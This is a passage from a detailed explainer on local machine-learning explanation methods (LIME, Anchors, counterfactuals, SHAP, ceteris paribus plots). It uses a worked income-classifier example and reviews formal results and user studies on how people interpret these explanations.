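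The CALM user study is one of the closest to testing how people read ceteris paribus plots. Its 25 participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour of the day affected predicted bike rentals. Thirteen rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning and data analysis. Participants got 54% right with conditional curves and 34% with a main curve plus heatmaps. They saw the conditional curves first, after a practice round on a simpler example, so the comparison wasn't even.

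The scores with curves alone are more informative about ceteris paribus plots. Participants answered 83% of the practice questions correctly. On the bike data, however, only 40% could work out how long it took for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, even though they had instructions and half of them had relevant experience. Measuring a change along a complicated curve is evidently hard, though reading a height off a simple one may be easy. Unlike ordinary profiles, CALM's curves also mark where another feature's effect changes.

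*FINCH* (2025), a tool for showing interactions around one instance, had a similar result with participants experienced in machine learning. They quickly understood the display for a single feature, but all of them struggled with the one for interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Lay users would probably find it at least as hard.

*Explaining AI Without Code* reports more encouraging results. Its 20 participants, both novices and experts, used a tool that included partial dependence plots, and at least 80% succeeded at each explanation task. But partial dependence plots show the average prediction for a population, and success at these tasks doesn't show that people can tell an average from a prediction about themselves.

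A program can also state a profile's result in a sentence, such as "changing your degree from no to yes switches the prediction". People then don't have to read an axis or find a threshold, so understanding the sentence isn't evidence that they can read the plot. Warren and colleagues tested counterfactual sentences of this kind about drink-driving, and people understood them better for categorical features than for numeric ones.

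A curve might help most with numeric features, because it shows what happens between and beyond the two values that a sentence gives. But the ranges that VanNostrand and colleagues tested worked about equally well whether they were shown as sentences, tables or number lines, so the extra information may matter more than the picture. A sentence could also include what Ana's curve for hours leaves out: "Changing your hours makes no difference while you have no degree, but with a degree you would need at least 40."

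## What each explanation implies about the others

Ana's four explanations are all correct, yet a reader who lays them side by side could think that some of them must be wrong:

| Fact about Ana | LIME weight | Nearest counterfactuals | Anchor | Score if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investment gain | −4 | changed in one | included | 6, above $50,000 |
| Married | +2 | unchanged | left out | 0, no flip |
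| No degree | −2 | changed in one | included | 4, above $50,000 |
| 40 hours | 0 | unchanged | left out | 2, no flip |

Marriage and the missing degree have LIME weights of the same absolute size, but marriage appears in neither the counterfactuals nor the anchor. LIME ranks facts by how far they move the score in either direction, whereas counterfactuals and anchors concern one particular outcome, and marriage moves the score away from the outcome Ana got.

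Working hours are more troubling. All four explanations suggest that the classifier ignores them, but they would decide its prediction if Ana had a degree. Each method misses this for a different reason. LIME's bins cancel out the effect, the ceteris paribus profile holds her education fixed, the counterfactual changes only her education, and the anchor covers only people without a degree. Agreement between the four is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

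### Exact rules and the changes that break them

Anchors and counterfactuals are much more closely connected when both are exact. A *flipping set* is a set of features that can give Ana the other prediction when only those features are changed. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it can do this. An exact rule, as before, is a minimal set of her feature values that guarantees the prediction for every possible row that shares them.

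Every exact rule must include at least one feature from every flipping set. Some change to only the features in a flipping set gives Ana the other prediction. If an exact rule included none of those features, the changed row would still satisfy the rule and so would have to receive the original prediction, which is a contradiction.

Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one from every minimal flipping set, fixing those features at Ana's values guarantees her prediction. Otherwise, some row would match Ana on all of those features and still get the other prediction. The features on which that row differs from her would then contain a minimal flipping set that shares no features with the fixed set, which contradicts the assumption.

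Changing either Ana's degree or her gain alone flips the prediction. Changing only her marriage, her hours or both can't raise her score above 2. Her minimal flipping sets are therefore {degree} and {gain}. An exact rule has to include a feature from each set, so her only exact rule is "no degree, no gain".

A prediction can have more than one rule. If Ana were unmarried, her score would be 0. A gain would still flip the prediction, but a degree would flip it only if she were also married, so the minimal flipping sets would be {gain} and {married, degree}. These sets give two exact rules, "no gain, no degree" and "no gain, unmarried", and a program that returned only one of them would not show that the other exists.

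In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this duality for classifiers in general, building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. It follows that a feature belongs to some exact rule if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a separate result. This is why Ana's marriage, which is in no exact rule, is also in no minimal flipping set.

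### Why the duality fails for sampled explanations

An anchor can have exceptions, so it doesn't have to share a feature with every flipping set, as an exact rule would. In the population where only 4% of people have investment gains, Ana's anchor is "no degree", which shares no feature with the flipping set {gain}. Changing her gain flips the prediction while the anchor still applies, so it produces one of these exceptions.

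The conflicts that Siala and colleagues found between anchors on Adult arise because anchors can be inexact. Two exact rules with opposite predictions can never cover the same row.

DiCE also doesn't fit the pattern, because its rows are valid counterfactuals but the list may be incomplete and the changes may not be minimal. If Ana received only "with a degree", she could correctly infer that every exact rule includes her lack of a degree, but not that lacking a degree is enough to guarantee the prediction.

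Unnecessary changes make rules even harder to infer from counterfactuals. In the pair of counterfactuals with the lowest DiCE loss, one changes her degree and hours and the other changes her gain and marriage. Choosing one feature from each gives four candidate rules, including "married, 40 hours", but only "no degree, no gain" is a real rule. A reader can still check a rule against any valid counterfactual. If the counterfactual changes none of the features in the rule, the rule has an exception.

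### What has to stay the same

A flipping set only shows that changing its features *can* flip the prediction. Whether a change does so may depend on features outside the set. The explanations in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore include the features to change, their new values and a *support*, which is the set of features that must keep their present values to guarantee the new prediction. All other features may vary.

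A counterfactual's support comes from an exact rule for the altered row. If Ana had a degree, the exact rule for her new prediction would be "married, with a degree, 40 hours". Removing the degree, which is the change itself, leaves her marriage and hours as the support. Her anchor and nearest counterfactuals omit both of these facts. The counterfactual "with an investment gain" needs no support, because anyone with a gain scores at least 4.

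Someone planning a change can use a support, like a counterfactual region, to see what she has to keep. On tree ensembles and neural networks, counterfactual regions generally required no more changes than the single rows returned by popular methods, but they require access to the model's internals, as exact rules do.

### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Real models rarely have features that are perfectly necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues turned both ideas into matters of degree. A feature value is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the prediction while other features vary. They estimate both with a program that generates counterfactuals:

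necessity = distinct valid counterfactuals found by changing only this feature / number requested

sufficiency = share found when all features may change − share found when this feature stays fixed

The same formulas work for a group of features. For Ana, with one counterfactual requested and a search that never misses one, they give:

| Facts | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 1 | 0 |
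| No gain | 1 | 0 |
| Married | 0 | 0 |
| 40 hours | 0 | 0 |
| No degree and no gain together | 1 | 1 |

Neither fact is sufficient alone because the other can still change. Together they are, as the duality requires.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues applied the scores to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for 200 people from each of three datasets. On the German credit data, the necessity of the top three features never exceeded 50% and was often below 30%. Results on Adult were similar but less pronounced. On Lending Club, by contrast, changing LIME's top feature, usually the loan grade, was nearly always enough to produce a counterfactual. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, but LIME's second feature on Adult, most often education, was an exception.

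Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult and German credit and below 20% on Lending Club. The test is strict because the score depends on whether a search can find exceptions, whereas an anchor's precision depends on how common they are. Ana's lack of a degree has a sufficiency of 0 in the table, although 90% of people without a degree get the same prediction as she does.

The necessity score also depends on how many distinct counterfactuals a feature can supply. A yes-or-no feature can supply only one, so its necessity can't exceed 25% when the program requests four. The loan grade has seven levels, so it can't supply eight. Changing lower-ranked features flipped German credit predictions almost every time, but the program could change all 17 of them at once and only one of the top three. The results still show that changing a high-ranked feature isn't guaranteed to flip the outcome.

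### How far the rankings agree

Counterfactuals can also rank features. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues scored each feature by the share of counterfactuals in which it changed. If Ana receives the counterfactuals "with a degree" and "with an investment gain", the two changed features score one half each and the others score 0. In the pair with the lowest DiCE loss, all four features score one half, so the diversity term can leave every feature tied.

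A small example from the same paper shows why a ranking by counterfactuals can differ from LIME's even without a diversity term. A model predicts "yes" if

0.45 × *x*₁ + 0.1 × *x*₂ ≥ 0.5

and both features equal 1, which gives 0.55. LIME and SHAP rank *x*₁ far above *x*₂. But lowering *x*₁ to 0.88 flips the prediction, and so does lowering *x*₂ to 0.49. The weaker feature has to move further, yet it can reverse the outcome by itself.

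How much the rankings differed in practice depended heavily on the size of the table:

| Data | Features | LIME and SHAP | DiCE compared with LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 | strong agreement | weaker as more counterfactuals are requested |
| Lending Club | 8 | strong agreement | good agreement, mostly because of the loan grade |
| German credit | 20 | some disagreement | correlation below 0.25, sometimes negative |
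| Hospital admissions | 222 | almost no correlation | closer to LIME than to SHAP |

These comparisons use importance scores averaged over 200 people, which hides differences between individual explanations. On Adult, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP ranked occupation, race and type of employer higher. LIME's and DiCE's rankings differed significantly for every feature. On German credit, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two for 98% of people.

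Such differences could change the result of an audit. For the hospital model, LIME gave most importance to patients' complaints, so an auditor using only LIME might see little reason to worry about fairness. DiCE and SHAP gave more weight to demographic features such as race and gender.

Some of the disagreement may come from DiCE's preference for diversity. Wachter and colleagues' method, which has no diversity term, agreed moderately with LIME and SHAP on the German credit data. Ignatiev and colleagues also reported in 2020 that SHAP's explanations correlated strongly with exact flipping sets. But Ana's case shows that correct explanations of different kinds can disagree even when both are exact, so a difference between two such methods' rankings isn't evidence that either has failed.

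### What an attribution can reveal about a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for SHAP and similar methods, using an attribution to predict the effect of a change can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the instance's output and the average output. If a model has no interactions, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would have if its part of the model were the whole model.

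The theorem also assumes a continuous feature, some reference data outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, that is flexible enough to behave differently near the instance than further away. It doesn't cover yes-or-no features such as Ana's degree, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for features with more than a few values.

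Two invented models show how it works. Both use only weekly hours, and the five values are equally common:

| Weekly hours | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Score in model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A person who works 40 hours scores 2 in both models, and the average score is 1.2, so SHAP attributes +0.8 to her hours in both. Ten more hours would raise her score in model A and lower it in model B. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it compares her score with an average over the whole range of hours, including weeks very different from hers.

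Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two behaviours a reader might want to tell apart. Whatever method the reader uses to interpret the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the worst-case chance of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance when the second is. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

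The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete. Ana's weights add up to −4, although her score equals the average. LIME can still be unreliable, though. With a separate bin for each of the five values, the library's version gives 40 hours a weight of 2 − (0 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = +1 in both models. A version that fits a line to nearby values without binning would distinguish the two models.

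Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME in practice, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people and doesn't apply to linear models. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tables, on subjects including wine, credit approval and the age of shellfish. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every case. An unbinned version of LIME with a narrow neighbourhood sometimes did much better but failed in many cases. This fits Chen and colleagues' furniture experiment, in which only LIME helped.

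Their remedy is to run the model on altered rows and check the output. Doing this for one feature gives a ceteris paribus profile. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features change together. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with a sensitivity above 90%, whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes the model's output changes no faster than its inputs.

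### Useful advice and stable advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models no explanation method can be both *recourse sensitive* and *robust*. Recourse sensitivity means that if a person can reach a better outcome, the explanation should point towards a change that achieves it. Robustness means that people who differ very little should get similar explanations. This conflict also affects LIME.

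Suppose a lender's model scores people by how far their working week is from 40 hours and approves those at least 10 hours away. Nobody can change their week by more than 15 hours. Someone who works 34 hours can get approval only by working less, and someone who works 46 only by working more. An explanation that uses a single signed number to show which way to change hours must therefore be negative at 34 and positive at 46. If that number changes smoothly with hours, it must be zero somewhere in between, where the explanation would indicate no change for a person who could have reached approval.

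The theorem requires features that can vary continuously over a greater distance than the person can move, so it doesn't apply to Ana's table of 24 rows. Its other conditions are mild. It covers every method that returns one number per feature, including LIME and SHAP. It also covers single counterfactuals, since the difference between the old row and the new one is also one number per feature. A method can lack both properties, as LIME does when its weights jump at bin boundaries and don't point towards a change that flips the prediction.

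Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, because the purpose of the advice is recourse. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if any is within reach, and under their conditions it changes abruptly only where two counterfactuals are equally near. Such ties may be rare, but anyone close to a tie has near neighbours who receive very different advice. If the approved rows form a single region without dents or gaps, as with a linear model, there are no ties and the conflict disappears.

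Returning several options can also avoid the conflict. People who work 39 and 41 hours could both receive "at most 30 hours, or at least 50", which is another reason for DiCE to return multiple answers, besides giving people a choice. A ceteris paribus profile for hours would also show both people the same curve, with the dot in a slightly different place.

### Inferences that hold and inferences that don't

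The table lists ordinary anchors separately from exact rules because only exact rules support firm conclusions about counterfactuals. All the inferences are about the model's output, not a person's real income.

| Explanation | A reader may infer | A reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME ranking | Among the weighted perturbations, rows that share this value score higher or lower on average than the rest | Changing the top feature flips the prediction; a feature with zero weight never matters; a positive weight means that a higher value helps |
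| Counterfactual | This exact row gets the other prediction; every exact rule includes at least one of the changed features | The model ignores the unchanged features; no other change would work; the flip survives if something else changes too |
| Anchor from samples | Nearly all rows that meet the conditions get this prediction, in the population sampled | People outside the rule get the other prediction; features outside the rule can't flip it |
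| Exact rule | No change to the other features can flip the prediction; every flipping set includes a feature from the rule | Breaking one condition is enough to flip it; this is the only rule |
| Ceteris paribus profile | The output at each plotted value with everything else fixed; if the prediction flips, every exact rule includes this feature | A flat curve means the feature is irrelevant; two profiles together show the effect of changing both features |

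## Experiments that compare explanation types

Experiments that put several kinds of explanation side by side are rare. When Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, looked for user studies that compared local, model-agnostic explanations from at least two methods, he found seven. Four of the more detailed comparisons, including two that explained whole models, each favour something different:

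| Study | What participants had to do | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Predict the model's output for new or altered cases | LIME, on Adult only |
| Delaunay | Name the features the model had used | Anchors |
| *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* | Judge whether statements were true, false or impossible to infer | Maps of two features for what the explanation showed, counterfactuals for what it left out |
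| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Predict the output, or change one feature to flip it | Weights or rules, depending on the data |

The studies differed in their tasks, scoring methods, data and how they displayed the explanations. Any of these differences could change which explanation type performs best.

### Before and after seeing an explanation

Hase and Bansal ran the most careful test of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They compared LIME and Anchors with three other methods. The first gives a counterfactual and lists, step by step, the edits that lead to it. The second uses a neural network that classifies each case by its similarity to typical cases, called prototypes, and shows the closest prototype. The third combines the other four methods.

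Thirty-two students completed 39 tests between them and gave 2,166 answers, some about Adult and some about film reviews. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy, and predicted the model's output for the copy. They did this first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. On Adult, each copy had one to three features changed at random. Half of the copies kept the original prediction.

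The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students had seen explanations:

| Explanation | Adult | Film reviews | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Counterfactual with steps | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
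| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant (p = .014 for LIME and .032 for prototypes). On Adult, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about −4 to 14 points for Anchors. The data therefore suggest that LIME helped on Adult, but they don't show that it helped more than Anchors.

Even the evidence for LIME is weaker than you might expect from the number of answers, because each of the ten combinations of explanation and dataset had only about four students. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of .014 or lower about 13% of the time. Students also answered the same questions twice, so practice could have raised their scores. The effect of practice was probably small, since students who saw the combined explanation had the same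 practice and gained almost nothing on Adult.

Ana's row shows why altered cases might suit LIME. Twenty-one rows differ from hers on one to three features. Her anchor, "no degree, no gain", determines the class of the five that still meet both conditions. The counterfactuals "with a degree" and "with an investment gain" determine the class of one row each. Adding up her LIME weights and the constant of 6 gives the right class for 20 of the 21. The exception is a married degree holder with no gain who works 20 hours.

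Hase and Bansal displayed the constant, so their students could have done this sum. But across both datasets, LIME's gain on altered cases was no larger than Anchors' gain. Either the students didn't do the sum, or LIME's weights described the real models less well than they describe Ana's classifier.

One of the film reviews shows how an anchor can fail in this test. The model had rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". In the altered review, that word became "teary", so the anchor no longer applied. LIME did no better, because it gave tiny weights to the words that changed. After students had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers about this review were correct, and no method raised their accuracy above its earlier level.

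The results for the combined explanation are a reason not to simply show people everything. On Adult, students rated it 5.1 out of 7, second only to LIME's 5.4, but it raised their accuracy by just 0.3 points. The extra material may have made the explanation seem more complete while giving students too much to remember. Some reported that it was hard to retain what they had learned until the prediction round.

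### Predicting an output and changing it

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a neural network's predictions about wine or mushrooms. One group of participants saw the weights of a linear surrogate, another saw a surrogate decision tree, whose branches are rules, and a third saw a mixture. Everyone made 40 predictions with feedback, with an explanation visible for only some of them. They then had 40 attempts to flip a prediction by moving the slider for one feature.

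These three differences between weights and rules were significant:

| Data and task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine: predict the output, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms: predict the output, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine: change a feature to flip the output | 43.6% | 26.8% |

The advantage of rules depended heavily on people being able to see them. When the tree disappeared, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had seen the reason in earlier interviews with 24 students. People followed a visible tree easily, but mixed up its features and cut-offs when working from memory. With weights, they could manage with a rough sense of which features mattered and in which direction.

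This advantage of weights may not extend to LIME. The weights and the tree described the whole model, so they stayed the same in every trial and people could gradually learn them. LIME computes new weights for each person whose prediction it explains, and an anchor may not apply to the next case. Someone who remembers Ana's explanation perfectly may therefore be unable to predict her neighbour's result.

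The tree may partly explain the poor results for rules on the slider task. Bin Rawshan and colleagues made sure that each surrogate agreed with the neural network 90% of the time for the cases shown, but this is weak evidence of how well they agree after someone moves a slider. The instructions asked people to change the feature as little as possible. Participants with rules made smaller changes, probably because they remembered the exact cut-offs and went just past them. If the neural network changed its prediction slightly later than the tree, the attempt failed even though the person had read the tree correctly.

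A simulation by Bin Rawshan and colleagues supports this account. They built a computer model of how people remember and apply explanations, and fitted it to each participant's answers. Simulated people who went further past the cut-off succeeded more often. They also estimated from the model that people given rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, which was quick but rarely worked. These figures are estimates of what people were thinking, and the simulation matched real accuracy less closely on the slider task (correlation 0.72) than on the prediction task (0.91).

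Hase and Bansal's students averaged 63% on altered cases before seeing explanations, but guessing would have scored 50% because they chose between only two answers. The lower 43.6% in *Rules or Weights?* therefore doesn't mean that its participants understood the model less well.

In some experiments, people make the actual decision instead of predicting the model's. Meza Martínez describes one by Jesus and colleagues (2021), in which fraud analysts worked with LIME, SHAP or a third kind of explanation, all presented as text. Their decisions were most precise, but also slowest, when they had no explanation. An explanation could help someone predict a model without helping them do the job the model is meant to support, especially when the model is wrong.

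### How the data change the result

Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules did better on mushrooms because the relationships there are less linear. A tree can capture interactions that a single weight per feature can't. For example, a tree for Ana's classifier could use hours only for people with a degree. The mushroom tree also had two fewer end points, so it may simply have been easier to read.

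Participants' prior knowledge also matters. *Rules or Weights?* called the two classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms or good wine. Hase and Bansal used topics their students already knew something about, and accuracy before any explanation was 71% on Adult and 63% on film reviews. Adult left less room for improvement, yet it is where LIME clearly helped. A plausible reason is that every Adult row has the same few columns, so a weight learned from one person may apply to another, whereas most words in one film review don't appear in the next.

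Delaunay ran the same experiment on a table about obesity and a table about defendants' risk of reoffending, and got different results for some measures. On the obesity data, but not the reoffending data, the type of explanation affected how well people thought they understood individual predictions. Delaunay offers two reasons: the obesity table had 15 features and the other had eight, and people were more likely to have opinions about the causes of obesity than about reoffending. A study that used only one of these tables could have reached a different conclusion about whether the type of explanation matters.

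The kind of model being explained can also affect the results. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* explained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted to a probability, to about half its participants and a decision tree to the others. The two groups were about equally good at understanding what the explanations showed. But people in the decision tree group were less likely to notice when an explanation didn't contain the answer, perhaps because a tree looks so simple that it seems complete.

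### Naming the model's features

Delaunay recruited 280 people online and showed each of them a neural network's predictions with one type of explanation (LIME, Anchors or a counterfactual method called Growing Fields) or none. Each combination of dataset, explanation type and display format had 20 participants. For each of four cases, participants guessed the outcome, saw the network's prediction and any explanation, and then selected the features they thought had most influenced the prediction.

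Delaunay scored these selections against the explanation itself:

precision = selected features that appear in the explanation / all selected features

recall = selected features that appear in the explanation / all features in the explanation

Precision here describes a person's answer and is unrelated to the precision of an anchor. On the obesity data, median precision was 0.9 with anchors, above 0.5 with LIME and about 0.3 with counterfactuals. The control group, which saw only the predictions, scored about the same as the counterfactual group. The type of explanation also significantly affected precision on the reoffending data.

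Delaunay concludes that rules are the most effective way to explain how the system works. The measure doesn't support such a broad claim, because it lowers people's scores for naming features that the model used but the explanation omitted, and counterfactuals omit the most. In Delaunay's illustration, the counterfactual named two features, the anchor three and the LIME chart five. Someone choosing at random from the table's 15 features would have an expected precision of 0.13, 0.20 and 0.33, respectively.

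Suppose a reader correctly works out that Ana's classifier uses investment gains, marriage and degrees, and selects those three. The score depends on which explanation she happened to get:

| Explanation shown | Features it contains | Precision of the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME weights other than 0 | gain, marriage, degree | 3/3 |
| Anchor | gain, degree | 2/3 |
| Counterfactual "with a degree" | degree | 1/3 |

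The reader has the same correct belief in each case. With the counterfactual, she would get full marks only if she assumed that the classifier uses nothing but the degree, which is one of the mistakes that counterfactuals can cause. Low precision may therefore mean that people *didn't* take the counterfactual for a complete list of the features used. Delaunay partly acknowledges this, noting that the score compares answers with the explanation and that readers of a counterfactual can't tell whether other features played a role. He suggests that they relied on their own preconceptions instead.

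Counterfactuals do better on recall. Delaunay reports that people with any explanation had higher recall than the control group on the obesity data, and that people with counterfactuals identified the features the counterfactuals mentioned. However, recall doesn't penalise extra features, so people can raise it by selecting many of them, and high recall alone doesn't show that they understood the explanation.

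The size of the bias can't explain everything. LIME's explanations tended to name more features than anchors, which should have raised their precision, yet anchors scored much higher. A condition is either in a rule or not, whereas the reader of a LIME chart has to decide which of the shrinking bars still count as important. Rules seem clearer for the narrow purpose of telling people which features an explanation contains.

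### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured both sides of this problem separately. Its 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, each saw four explanations of predictions about disease risk:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model as a whole;
- a *decision surface*, which is a ceteris paribus plot for two features at once, drawn as a map of the predicted class;
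- a counterfactual, as a sentence;
- the model itself, either as a tree or as an equation with a table of weights.

For each one, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to confirm or refute one statement but not the other. On the statement that the explanation could settle, 85% were right with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. The 85% is encouraging for ceteris paribus plots in general. The result for the model itself shows that people can't necessarily use a rule even when they see all of it.

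When a statement was about something the explanation did not show, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% correctly chose "cannot infer". The study's regression coefficients imply roughly 20% to 27% for the other three explanation types. Choosing at random among the three answers would score 33%. So most people felt that the explanation supported an answer when it didn't. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

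The statements were not equally difficult, which affects the comparison. For the decision surface, participants could look up a point on the map. According to one counterfactual, a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 29. Participants had to judge whether a glucose level of 160 and a body mass index of 35 would have left the result unchanged. The correct answer was "true", but to work this out they had to use a note saying that the counterfactual was the smallest possible change. A reader who remembered only that a counterfactual describes a single altered row would have chosen "cannot infer" and been marked wrong.

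The questions about missing information were more comparable, at least for the decision surface and the counterfactual. With both, people had to recognise that they couldn't tell whether glucose and body mass index were the two most influential features, and more people did so with the counterfactual. The decision surface's two labelled axes may suggest that those features matter most, although the researchers had picked them at random from the features the model used.

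One of the statements for the feature importance chart was that a higher body mass index and age would increase the predicted risk. The chart couldn't support this because its bars had no direction, but almost anyone would expect it, so prior knowledge may have misled people as much as the chart did. The chart also described the whole model rather than one prediction, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a signed LIME chart.

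The researchers explained models simple enough that they could check every statement exactly, so people were not misled by an inaccurate surrogate. People made mistakes in reading correct explanations, and the errors in a real LIME or Anchors explanation would add to those mistakes.

### Charts, sentences and other displays

Different explanations usually come in different formats, so comparing a LIME chart with a counterfactual sentence also compares their formats. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* gave each explanation its usual format because an unfamiliar one might have made it worse. This is reasonable for predicting how people will interpret existing tools, but it doesn't show how much of the decision surface's success was due to its being a picture.

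Delaunay separated the effect of explanation type from that of format by showing every explanation both as a bar chart and as a bulleted list. The bars for an anchor showed how much confidence each condition added. In one example, confidence rose from 50% to 71% and then to 90%. The bars for a counterfactual showed how far each change moved the prediction. Format had no detectable effect on precision in either table, whereas explanation type had a large effect. Format is therefore unlikely to explain why anchors did so well on precision.

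On the obesity data, people had higher recall (they found more of the relevant features) with a list than with a chart when the explanation came from LIME or Anchors, but higher recall with a chart when it was a counterfactual. Delaunay had expected the opposite for LIME, which is normally shown as a chart, and for counterfactuals, which are normally given as text. Each group had 20 people, so I would want to see this pattern again before basing a design on it.

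A change within one format can also matter more than the choice between formats. In CoAX, for example, people predicted wine and forest types much better from signed bars than from unsigned ones, although both came from the same kind of linear explanation. Hase and Bansal's LIME display included the constant, the sum of the weights and the predicted output. Delaunay rescaled the weights to fit the predicted probability and merged the smallest ones into a bar called "Other features". Readers can do different things with each of these LIME explanations, so a result for "LIME" partly reflects how the chart was designed.

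### What people like and where they look

In *Does this Explanation Help?*, Meza Martinez, Nadj and colleagues (2023) redesigned the displays of LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE over several rounds with users. They then compared them in a laboratory with an eye tracker, which records where on a screen a person looks. The explanations concerned a neural network's decisions on German loan applications, according to Meza Martínez's dissertation.

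In the three online rounds, each participant saw one kind of explanation. They studied eight applications with the model's decisions and explanations, then predicted its decisions for eight new ones without explanations. In the laboratory, participants saw all four kinds, each for one approved and one rejected application, and made no predictions. The researchers recorded their gaze, asked how satisfying and useful they found each explanation, had them rank the four kinds, and interviewed them.

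This design works well for finding out which displays people prefer, because everyone can compare the same four directly, but it can't show which one taught them most about the model. People may look at a chart for a long time because it is informative or because it is confusing, and the interviews can help distinguish these reasons only if people know why they were looking.

Preferences didn't match understanding in the other comparisons either. Delaunay found no correlation between how well people felt they understood the network and how accurately they named the features in its explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people rated feature importance and decision surfaces as easier to understand than counterfactuals and did read them more accurately, but they also inferred more from these explanations than they should have. With feature importance, those who drew an unsupported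 conclusion were significantly more confident than those who saw that the question couldn't be answered from the chart.

Participants found counterfactuals the least detailed of the four explanations. This is a criticism, but thinking that information was missing may also have made participants less likely to fill it in with their own assumptions.

Ratings can also measure perceived fairness rather than understanding. Meza Martínez describes experiments by Binns and colleagues (2018) on how fair people considered automated decisions, with every explanation written as text. People considered a decision fairer when the explanation described which changes would have altered the result than when it described a similar case or demographic statistics. Explanations based on changes did not differ significantly from those listing each feature's influence. When Dodge and colleagues (2019) varied the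 fairness of the classifier, explanations based on changes were the most effective at exposing the difference. For somebody checking a model for discrimination, that result may matter more than how well an explanation helps people predict the next case.

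## Letting people ask for explanations one question at a time

In Hase and Bansal's study, students who saw four kinds of explanation together gained almost nothing on the Adult dataset. In a dialogue, a person instead picks a question, reads one answer and decides whether to ask another. Mindlin and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 with lay users and an income classifier, using LIME, DiCE, Anchors and ceteris paribus profiles to produce the answers.

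### Seven preset questions

The classifier was a random forest trained on a simplified version of Adult. People in the dialogue group clicked on questions from a list, and the answers appeared in a chat window:

| What the person could ask | Method | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most for this person | LIME | the top three, named in a sentence |
| Which features matter least | LIME | a sentence |
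| How strong each feature is | LIME | a chart |
| What would have to differ to switch the prediction | DiCE | a numbered list of scenarios |
| How much could change without switching it | Anchors | a list of conditions to keep |
| What happens if one chosen feature changes | Ceteris paribus | a sentence |
| How a feature's values are spread in the data | Simple statistics | a range and average, or a chart |

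A comparison group received a report with all the answers at once, in the same order. No participant could type a question. An earlier system, *TalkToModel* (2022), allows typed questions, but Mindlin and colleagues estimated that adapting the approach to a new dataset would require processing about 40,000 phrases.

The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants guessed the income class of ten people from prior knowledge alone.
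2. In each of ten rounds, they guessed the class of another person, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and then predicted the model's output for an altered copy of that person, with the changes highlighted.
3. They returned to the ten people from the first phase and predicted the model's output for each, without any help.

Mindlin and colleagues scored the first and last phases with a method from educational testing that accounts for some items being harder than others. They created the people shown in the second phase by changing a few features of the ten test people. The final test therefore shows how well participants could apply what they had learned to similar people, and is weaker evidence of how well they could apply it to others in the dataset.

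### Better predictions without a stronger feeling of understanding

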